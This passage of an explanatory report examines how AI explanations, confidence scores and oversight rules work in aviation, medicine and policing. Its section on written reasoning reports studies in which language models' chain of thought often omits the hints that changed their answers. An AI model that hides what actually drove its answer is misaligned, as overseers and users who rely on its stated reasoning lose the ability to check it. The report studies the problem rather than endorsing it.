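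This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual that someone has checked on the model makes a much narrower claim, which is true. Rudin also mentions a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray equipment. She thinks even an added explanation would have exposed the problem. An explanation too unreliable to justify one patient's diagnosis may still help a developer find a fault like this.

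Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate than black boxes when the data has meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. She also reasons that a limited set of data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This makes an accurate, readable model likely in many fields but doesn't prove that one exists for a particular task. Rudin therefore suggests banning a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally good readable model exists.

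The main objection to readable models is that a few simple rules can't usefully describe images, speech or text, because a pixel or a fragment of sound means little by itself. Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that limiting the number of pixels a model uses would make no sense. For images, she proposes a network that learns typical parts of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new picture by adding up its similarities to those parts, so the comparisons it displays are the ones that determined the answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. However, they are harder to train, and a user who sees two matching heads still doesn't know whether the network compared their colour or their shape.

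Concept bottleneck models first convert an image into concepts that people understand, then predict the label from those concepts, which a user can inspect and correct. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that passing precise probabilities for each concept raises accuracy, but the probabilities can carry extra information about the image. For example, a value of 0.83 for "beard" might help identify the person for reasons unrelated to beards, which would make the explanation unfaithful. In the paper's alternative, one model writes a caption and a separate model classifies it. A reader can see everything the second model receives, but the captioning model remains a black box.

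Rudin's case is strong for risk scores based on a few well-understood facts. Face matching is much harder with a readable model, so an officer's software will probably need either added explanations or good test evidence that doesn't depend on them.

### Written reasons from language models

Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, and many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often treat these steps as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as an explanation. The share was 16 of 42 among medical papers and 17 of 27 among papers on autonomous systems.

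To test whether a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's main result, which is that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

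Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers, in 41,832 total runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no strong link to model size, and also varied with the type of hint.

| Hint that changed the answer | Share of cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
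|---|---|
| The model had supposedly given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion is probably the hint closest to everyday work. An intelligence analyst might mention her supervisor's view when she asks a model to assess a report. If that view changes the assessment, these results suggest that the model may well leave it out of its reasoning.

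Users may never see the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI systems, found that OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and that some Anthropic models omit it by default.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same cases raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. His figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that in the Anthropic study. He thinks more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and looser criteria may explain the gap.

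A deeper objection is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in one setting the figure reached 60%. They also generated repeated answers to see whether the hint would eventually appear in the reasoning. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. Incompleteness therefore explains part of the failure rate. But an account that omits the deciding factor can still mislead a user who reads only one answer, even if everything in it is true.

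Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the task without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models needed written steps to solve. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly showed neither the steps nor the use of a clue. The models often left simple clues unmentioned. A supervisor's opinion is a simple clue, so users cannot rely on the reasoning to disclose its influence.

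These findings may not hold for newer systems. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, October 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its models' design so they can think for longer before producing each piece of written reasoning. The article warns that this may make the reasoning less transparent.

A language model's claim is easier to check when it is a counterfactual. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. They ran each model on every possible combination of those facts, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. When asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that changed the prediction but altered the facts far more than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When asked for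 the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed the facts too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and short logical inferences so that the models' own predictions would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that succeeded. Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from more capable models, but they gave the models the harder task of finding the smallest edit that would change the prediction.

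Kalyvas and colleagues also told the models to identify the key evidence before editing. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits more closely matched the evidence that human readers had marked, but less faithful, because the edits changed the models' predictions less often.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score estimates how likely a result is to be right, without giving a reason. It is calibrated if results with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. Developers of face-matching software can convert its similarity scores into probabilities using pairs of photographs for which they know whether both show the same person.

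To check calibration, testers group results by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its results that were correct. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 results.

| Stated confidence | Results | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 5 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of results, is 4 percentage points. This average is called the expected calibration error. This system is overconfident when it reports high scores.

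A low calibration error can hide scores that are misleading for one group. Suppose the developers correct the system so that 475 of the 500 results in the last row are right, or 95%. If 450 of the 500 results are for adults and 440 of those are right, only 35 of the 50 for children are right. A result with a score of 95% then has about a 98% chance of being right for an adult, but 70% for a child. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that scores are useful. A system that is right nine times in ten could give every result a score of 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help an officer decide which faces to check.

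A score calibrated on test data can become wrong when the share of true matches changes. Suppose half of the pairs in a test were true matches, and a certain similarity score meant a 90% chance of a match. That score was therefore nine times as common among true matches as among false ones. Now suppose the software compares each traveller at a checkpoint with one watchlist photograph, and one traveller in 1,000 is the person shown. The screen would still show a 90% chance of a match, but there would be 999 false matches for every 9 true ones with that score, so the actual chance would be below 1%.

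Developers can correct for this if they know how common true matches are at the checkpoint. Rain, darkness or a new camera is harder to correct for, because it changes how similar the software rates two pictures of the same person. Correcting the scores requires new pictures taken in those conditions and a record of whether each one is a true match. Routine border checks seldom provide both, but an agency could collect them by sending its own staff through the checkpoint with valid and false documents.

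## Explanation requirements in safety-critical work

Most rules specify who must be able to check an AI system, either the user at the moment of decision or an authority that examines it before use. Regulators seldom require the system to explain every result to the person who acts on it. The European Union's AI Act sets general duties, while aviation and medicine have their own, more detailed rules.

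### The EU AI Act's general duties

Most duties in the 2024 AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in law enforcement or migration. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A software company might be the provider and a hospital the deployer.

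Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and any known circumstances that could reduce them. They must also describe human oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. For example, a provider whose face-matching software does badly with children's photographs would have to disclose this.

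Article 13 has two gaps for users. The instructions must cover the system's means of explaining its output only "where applicable", so a system that offers no explanations can still comply. The instructions also go to the deployer, so a hospital could receive a thorough manual that its nurses never see. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, justifies the law partly by saying that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Article 13 makes it easier for them to find out but does not guarantee that they can.

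Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the second gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the third, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, the fourth paragraph requires that overseers be able to:

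- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

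All of these apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and works. It is much harder to confirm that a nurse understands a system's limitations at the end of a night shift. (Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for some biometric identifications.)

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. According to the amendment's recitals, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though stricter rules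 apply to systems for public authorities.

The Act regulates civil aviation and motor vehicles mainly by amending those sectors' own laws, so that future technical rules must take its requirements into account. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to an autopilot or an automated car. An air traffic controller's protection will therefore depend on how aviation regulators turn the Act's general duties into specifications.

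### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is also the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others. The European Parliament had earlier warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. It cited experiments showing that this can give a system more autonomy than its supporting role was meant to allow, and called for safety by design and appropriate training. The final recitals do not include that discussion.

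Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the law makes the provider, and not the deployer, responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. The bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, and its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as design. For example, the software company can warn officers about automation bias, but it cannot stop a supervisor from demanding reasons only for rejected matches. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention the bias.

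Enforcement also requires proof that the bias occurred, and records of which recommendations overseers accepted and rejected may not provide it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One overseer studies them all and rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. Another rejects 10 at random to appear diligent. Both have overridden the system in 1% of cases, but the second will on average catch only one wrong recommendation in every ten batches of 1,000. To tell the two apart, a regulator must know which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions.

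Making overseers aware of automation bias is also a weak aim, because an overseer who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of the bias itself. More modestly, they propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias and human-AI interaction. Article 14(1)'s broader requirement that people can oversee the system effectively gives regulators a better basis for action than the awareness clause, but the Act doesn't define how many errors an effective overseer must catch.

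### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether oversight works. One is a checklist based on Article 14, which an auditor could use to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who miss most errors.

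The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving different explanations to different groups and seeing which group catches more errors. Because the researchers choose the cases, they know which outputs are wrong, which is hard to prove from real records.

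Such experiments can be large. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that overseers miss fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations. Even if the overseers catch every error, the test must contain at least 59 errors to give 95% confidence, because overseers who missed 5% would still catch 59 in a row about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If 1% of recommendations are wrong, as in the example above, the test needs about 5,900 cases. Researchers could shorten it by adding errors, but overseers who see errors more often may become more watchful than they are at work.

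Langer and colleagues list other drawbacks. The tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, results from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether an update or a change of staff calls for a new test. Small companies may be unable to afford the tests. But the researchers also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify it after the fact.

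One suggestion is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear pass to oversight that doesn't work, so the severity of a possible error would be a better reason to run an experiment. A checklist may be enough for a tool that sorts maintenance reports, but a hospital that relies on a doctor to catch wrong drug doses should test how many she catches.

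Technical standards could guide this choice, but the first one to support the Act covers providers' quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with that article. The presumption does not extend to human oversight.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its most detailed guidance on explanations in March 2024, in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper isn't binding, but it describes what EASA is likely to expect when companies seek approval for an AI system. Those expectations vary with how much authority the system has.

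| Level | Example | What the end-user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | A display that detects nearby aircraft | No more than with existing equipment |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Software that suggests where to divert a flight | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft | Enough to work with a system that has fixed tasks |
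| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared plan |
| 3A: supervised automation | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when needed |
| 3B: full automation | A flight with no human end-user | Nothing, because there is no end-user |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyze information but have no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision.

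Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. At Level 1, the user always does. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while the user oversees it and can override it. A controller who reads a suggested turn and radios it to the pilot is using the system at Level 1. If the software can send the instruction to the aircraft, it has reached Level 2.

#### A controller and a conflict

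Suppose two airliners are 60 nautical miles apart and flying towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. The gap closes by 15 nautical miles a minute. If the controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart, a common minimum, she has 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they come too close. The software proposes turning one of them 20 degrees to the right.

Under EASA's guidance, an explanation is relevant if the controller can use it to judge whether the proposed action is appropriate. The guidance lists what an explanation might contain, including the goal, the system's reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs and the sources of its data. For example, the display might show that a third aircraft rules out a climb, that a right turn adds less distance than a left turn, and that the wind figures come from an hour-old forecast. The controller can compare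 these with what she knows, so if a pilot has just reported a storm to the right, she can see that the software didn't take it into account.

If the software finds the conflict only when the aircraft are 20 nautical miles apart, she has one minute, including the time the pilot needs to answer and the aircraft needs to turn. EASA's paper recommends a concise explanation for this situation in one passage, but says in another that in a time-critical situation the user neither needs nor benefits from one in real time. Both are reasonable, depending on how critical the situation is. "Traffic above" takes a second to read and may be worth showing even with a minute left.

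The agency also recognises that much of the explanation happens before the shift, when controllers learn in training how the system usually works. They can then often interpret its actions without further information. EASA calls this "latent explainability". It works only to the extent that the training matches the current version of the software.

Other objectives in the paper require companies to decide when explanations will be available and to let users request more detail. Users must also receive timely information about unsafe operating conditions, and their training must include procedures for responding to warnings that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for or that its confidence is low. For example, the controller might get a warning that the closure of a large block of military airspace has produced unfamiliar traffic patterns, and would then have to work out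 conflicts without the software.

EASA's treatment of trust is less satisfactory. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while those with little trust may want more information to build trust and accept its decision. An explanation written to win acceptance could persuade the controller to follow a bad proposal. EASA does say that a warning about a malfunction would not increase trust, and it defines relevance in terms of judging an action, not accepting it. Companies would do better to design explanations that help users judge an action.

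Another objective requires companies to ensure that each explanation is valid. This comes closest to requiring faithful explanations, but the paper suggests no way to meet it, although it suggests ways to meet the objectives for clarity, relevance, detail and timing. The methods for testing heat maps and written reasons show how much work is still needed to check validity.

#### Developers and investigators

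EASA separates "operational explainability", for controllers, pilots and other end-users, from "development and post-operations explainability", for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and safety investigators. The second group needs detail about the system's inner workings to find its limits, detect bias in its data and explain its errors. They need this detail even at Level 3B, where there is no end-user to inform.

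Under the guidance, recording should start automatically by the time the system begins operating and continue until it stops. The data should let an investigator reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, see how the user and the system interacted, and identify when communication between them broke down. This may require images of the controller's workstation as well as voice recordings. On an aircraft, the memory that holds the data must survive a crash.

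The organisation that uses the system can also use the same data to monitor whether it operates safely, and the company that built it can check whether conditions still match its assumptions. These records might show a gradual change in traffic months before it causes an incident.

#### The rulemaking proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal to turn much of this thinking into detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. The proposal sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will connect this framework to existing aviation regulations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

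The proposal sets limits on what AI may do as well as rules for how companies must document it. EASA told Halldale that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning while in operation. Developers would have to update a model offline, through a controlled and documented process, so a controller would at least be working with the model that the authorities examined.

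The 2024 guidance has a similar restriction. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only for grades C to E, and would limit systems that learn without labelled examples to grade D. Because understanding of these models is limited, they are kept out of the most critical functions, however good their explanations look.

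The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper in June, which covers Level 3 systems whose human user is remote or absent. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that the agency doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

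### Medicine

US law uses a clinician's ability to check a recommendation to help decide whether software is a medical device at all. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images or certain signals and patterns.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records.
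3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, but it is not banned. The fourth criterion therefore leaves the checking to the clinician if she can examine the software's reasons herself. Otherwise, the FDA may examine the software.

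Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows the patient's latest kidney test and the guideline passage it applied. The doctor can read both and reach her own conclusion in a few minutes. If the program showed only "reduce dose, 94% confidence", she would have nothing to review.

According to the CITI Program, a training organisation, the FDA also recommends that the software come with a plain-language account of its intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The account should cover whether the data represent the intended patients, the results of clinical validation, and known limitations. The output for an individual patient should flag missing or unusual data. Much of this resembles the instructions under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, but puts more emphasis on the clinician who reads the result.

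#### Time-critical decisions

FDA's current guidance is the 29 January version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced the one issued on 6 January. It concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians don't have time to review the basis of a recommendation.

The previous guidance, from 2022, excluded such software under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that moving the issue to the fourth criterion leaves the FDA's overall approach the same. The new position is more logical, however, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, but there may be no time for anyone to check it.

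Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the change did not free urgent software from regulation, contrary to a common reading. It cites the guidance's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, which remains a regulated device. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider both how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. It also notes that one passage in the guidance still ties urgency to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

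Covington points out that the agency has not settled when a decision becomes time-critical. The 24-hour example shows that the term covers more than emergencies that unfold in seconds. A doctor might have several hours to respond to such a prediction and could read a good deal in that time. Developers of software for slower problems, such as an infection that worsens over two days, cannot easily tell whether the decisions it supports count as time-critical.

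Another weakness of the fourth criterion is that it requires only that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The software would still qualify if a doctor with 30 patients accepted every recommendation unread. Experiments with clinicians offer better evidence than a label about whether they review the basis. The reasons a language model writes may also leave out what determined its answer. A doctor can still check a cited test result or guideline against the original. She then knows whether the recommendation is medically justified, even if she doesn't know how the model arrived at it.

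#### The 2024 transparency principles

For software that does count as a device, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published non-binding guiding principles on transparency in June 2024. The principles apply to medical devices that use machine learning and are organised around who needs information, why, what, where, when and how.

The information is for patients, administrators and others, as well as the clinician who uses the device. It covers the device's purpose, how it fits into clinical work, its performance, its benefits and risks, and known biases or gaps in the evidence. The regulators favour putting information where people will use it, such as on the screen, and giving it when they need it, for example through an alert at a particular step or a notice after an update. They recommend human-centred design, which involves the intended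 users in developing and testing the device.

The principles call for communicating a device's logic when it is available, so they allow for useful devices that have no explanation a person could follow. Performance data and clear limits matter more for those devices. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool misses one in five small tumours can look for them herself, even if nobody can tell her why the tool misses them.

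### Relying on tests and a safety case

EASA's 2026 paper applies reasoning like the FDA's to software tools in aviation organisations. A tool may not need its own formal approval if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but it should be assessed in proportion to the risk if they rely on an output without verifying it. When a user has no time for an explanation, someone else must do the checking in advance.

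Aviation has long used a safety system that gives instructions without explaining them. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew descended as their own TCAS instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International procedures now direct pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. TCAS uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the case for obeying it rests on tests, training and the coordination between the two aircraft, none of which a pilot could assess during an alert.

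A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a car that keeps its lane on a motorway without the driver's help, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
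| The car detects obstacles in time to stop | Track tests, simulation and road trials | Objects or weather missing from the tests |
| It recognises conditions that it cannot handle | Tests in fog, roadworks and worn lane markings | Unfamiliar conditions that resemble normal ones |
| The driver can take over when asked | Experiments with distracted and tired drivers | Drivers who become less attentive over months of use |
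| The company will find and fix new problems | Recordings from cars on the road | Failures that leave no record |

Engineers and authorities can spend months looking for faults in the argument, which is an advantage over an explanation on the driver's screen. Writing the claims down also exposes assumptions. In the third row, the driver is part of the system, so the company has to test whether real people respond rather than assume that they will.

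Tests alone can support only modest claims about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes for no reason less than once in 10 million kilometres, a company needs about 30 million kilometres of driving without this happening. Even then, the result holds only for similar roads, weather and software. Explanations of how a model works help developers find weaknesses before they cause failures. If engineers learn that a model recognises lorries partly by their shadows, they have reason to test it on overcast days.

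EASA's 2024 guidance accepts that it may not always be possible to open the "black box" far enough to meet all of its objectives, and requires companies to address the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association would exclude such systems from safety-critical functions. The two positions are closer than they seem when engineers understand a system and only the pilot lacks time to read about it. When nobody understands the system, the positions conflict, and the safety case must rest almost entirely on tests, which give little reassurance about conditions they left out.

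A safety case can also be badly made. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. A safety case needs a reviewer who is independent of its writers and willing to reject it.

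#### The controller, the clinician, the driver and the investigator

Drivers usually have less time than controllers do. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, a car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after signalling the driver to take over before it begins stopping on its own. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in that time. The driver needs to look up, understand the road and take the wheel, so the car should give a clear request and leave the reason for later. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing an autonomous vehicle may demand long periods of vigilance, and an explanation at handover cannot replace that.

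| Person | Time available | Information required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Less than a minute to several minutes | The conflict, the proposed solution, a brief reason, and any warning about untested conditions | The aviation authority before use, and the controller when she has time |
| Clinician, routine decision | Minutes to days | The patient data used, the basis of the recommendation, validation results and known limits | The clinician |
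| Clinician, time-critical decision | Seconds to hours | A clear result, with any warning about missing or unusual data | The FDA, which regulates the software as a device |
| Driver | About 10 seconds | A clear request to take over | The vehicle approval authority |
| Investigator | Weeks to months | A time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and the user's actions | The investigation authority, using other recordings as well |

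Designers can change some of these times. Software that predicts conflicts ten minutes ahead would give the controller time to read a full explanation, but its predictions would be less certain. A 20-knot error in the forecast wind shifts an aircraft's predicted position by about a third of a nautical mile after one minute and by more than 3 nautical miles after ten. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, so earlier warnings would bring more false alarms, and the controller would receive more explanations of conflicts that were not going to happen.

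## Explanation requirements in surveillance, policing and intelligence

Police and intelligence officers may never find out whether a system's warning was right, whereas a pilot often finds out within minutes. When a camera misses a wanted man, there is no record of the mistake. The people such systems look for are very rare among the people they examine, and agencies keep many of their methods secret so that these targets can't evade them. People usually don't know that a system has assessed them, so they can't point out its errors.

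An officer in this position needs figures that someone else has collected, and people who never hear of a decision need someone else to check it for them.

### What an alert means when targets are rare

Suppose police set up a camera outside a railway station and compare 100,000 passing faces with a watchlist. The system flags 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. If 20 listed people pass, it flags 18 of them and about 10 others, so about 64% of the alerts are correct. If only 2 listed people pass, it still flags about 10 others, and about 15% of the alerts are correct.

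The software is the same on both days, and the scores on the officer's screen may be too. Officers compare the faces themselves before they stop anyone, which removes many of the false alerts. The last column of the table assumes they are as accurate as the Australian passport officers in the experiment by White and colleagues, who accepted 14% of false photographs and rejected 6% of valid ones.

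| Listed people who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Share right after an officer's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.8 on average | 10 | 15% | 55% |

The last column is probably too favourable, because the software picks out the passers-by who look most like someone on the list.

An alert that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given passer-by is on the list from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 7. That justifies a closer look and a polite question, but not handcuffing the person.

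The length of the watchlist also affects how many people are wrongly flagged. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives results from tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of the software that Essex Police use. With 18,000 images on the list, the software found 89% of the listed people and wrongly flagged 1 in 5,700 others. With 1,800 images, it found the same share but wrongly flagged only 1 in 57,000. If 20 listed people passed the station camera, about half of the alerts would be correct with the long list and 91% with the short one.

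Missed people are much harder to count than false alerts, so Cambridge University researchers paid actors to walk past the Essex cameras. At the threshold the police were using, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory. Essex Police had earlier reported one incorrect alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. Critics disputed the methods behind that assessment, and even if the figure is right, it does not measure how many people the system missed.

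Nobody knows in advance how many listed people will pass, but a force can record how many of its earlier alerts proved right. Besides the score, the two pictures and any warning about their age or quality, the officer therefore needs:

- the share of recent alerts in similar deployments that were right, such as "about one in seven";

- the reason the person is on the list, because a missing teenager and a violent suspect call for different approaches;
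- what the alert entitles her to do, and what she must confirm before going further.

### Arrests that followed a face match

Police also use retrospective face recognition after a crime, comparing a picture of an unknown suspect with a database. This has led to several documented wrongful arrests.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurred still from the shop's camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had seen only the recording of the theft, and she picked him. He spent about 30 hours in custody. He learned of the software's role because a detective remarked in front of him that the computer must have got it wrong.

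Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Again, a face search had produced her name, and a witness, this time the victim, had picked her photograph from a line-up. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the surveillance video was not visibly pregnant.

In both cases the witness's identification at the line-up added little to the match, because the software had selected the suspect for looking like the culprit and a witness was likely to pick them for the same reason. A detective who sees both in a file may still count them as two separate pieces of evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result, or to hold a line-up after a match without independent evidence linking the person to the crime.

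The British campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the cases of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden, London, who ended up in court. Nobody knows how many other cases there are. People who are arrested, questioned and released may never learn that police used software to pick them out.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside after football practice with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection system, which was monitoring the school's cameras, flagged the way he was holding the bag as a possible gun. Armed police later ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

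People had reviewed the alert twice before the police arrived. Omnilert's reviewers thought the object in the picture looked like a gun and sent the alert to the school district's safety staff, who concluded that there was no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support.

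The principal had received the original alert but had not registered the most important information, which was that the district's safety staff had reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. Everyone after her therefore acted on a claim that had already been rejected. The police department maintained that its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time. Seeing the picture might not have helped the officers, since Omnilert's reviewers had also mistaken the bag for a gun, but knowing about the district's later review would have.

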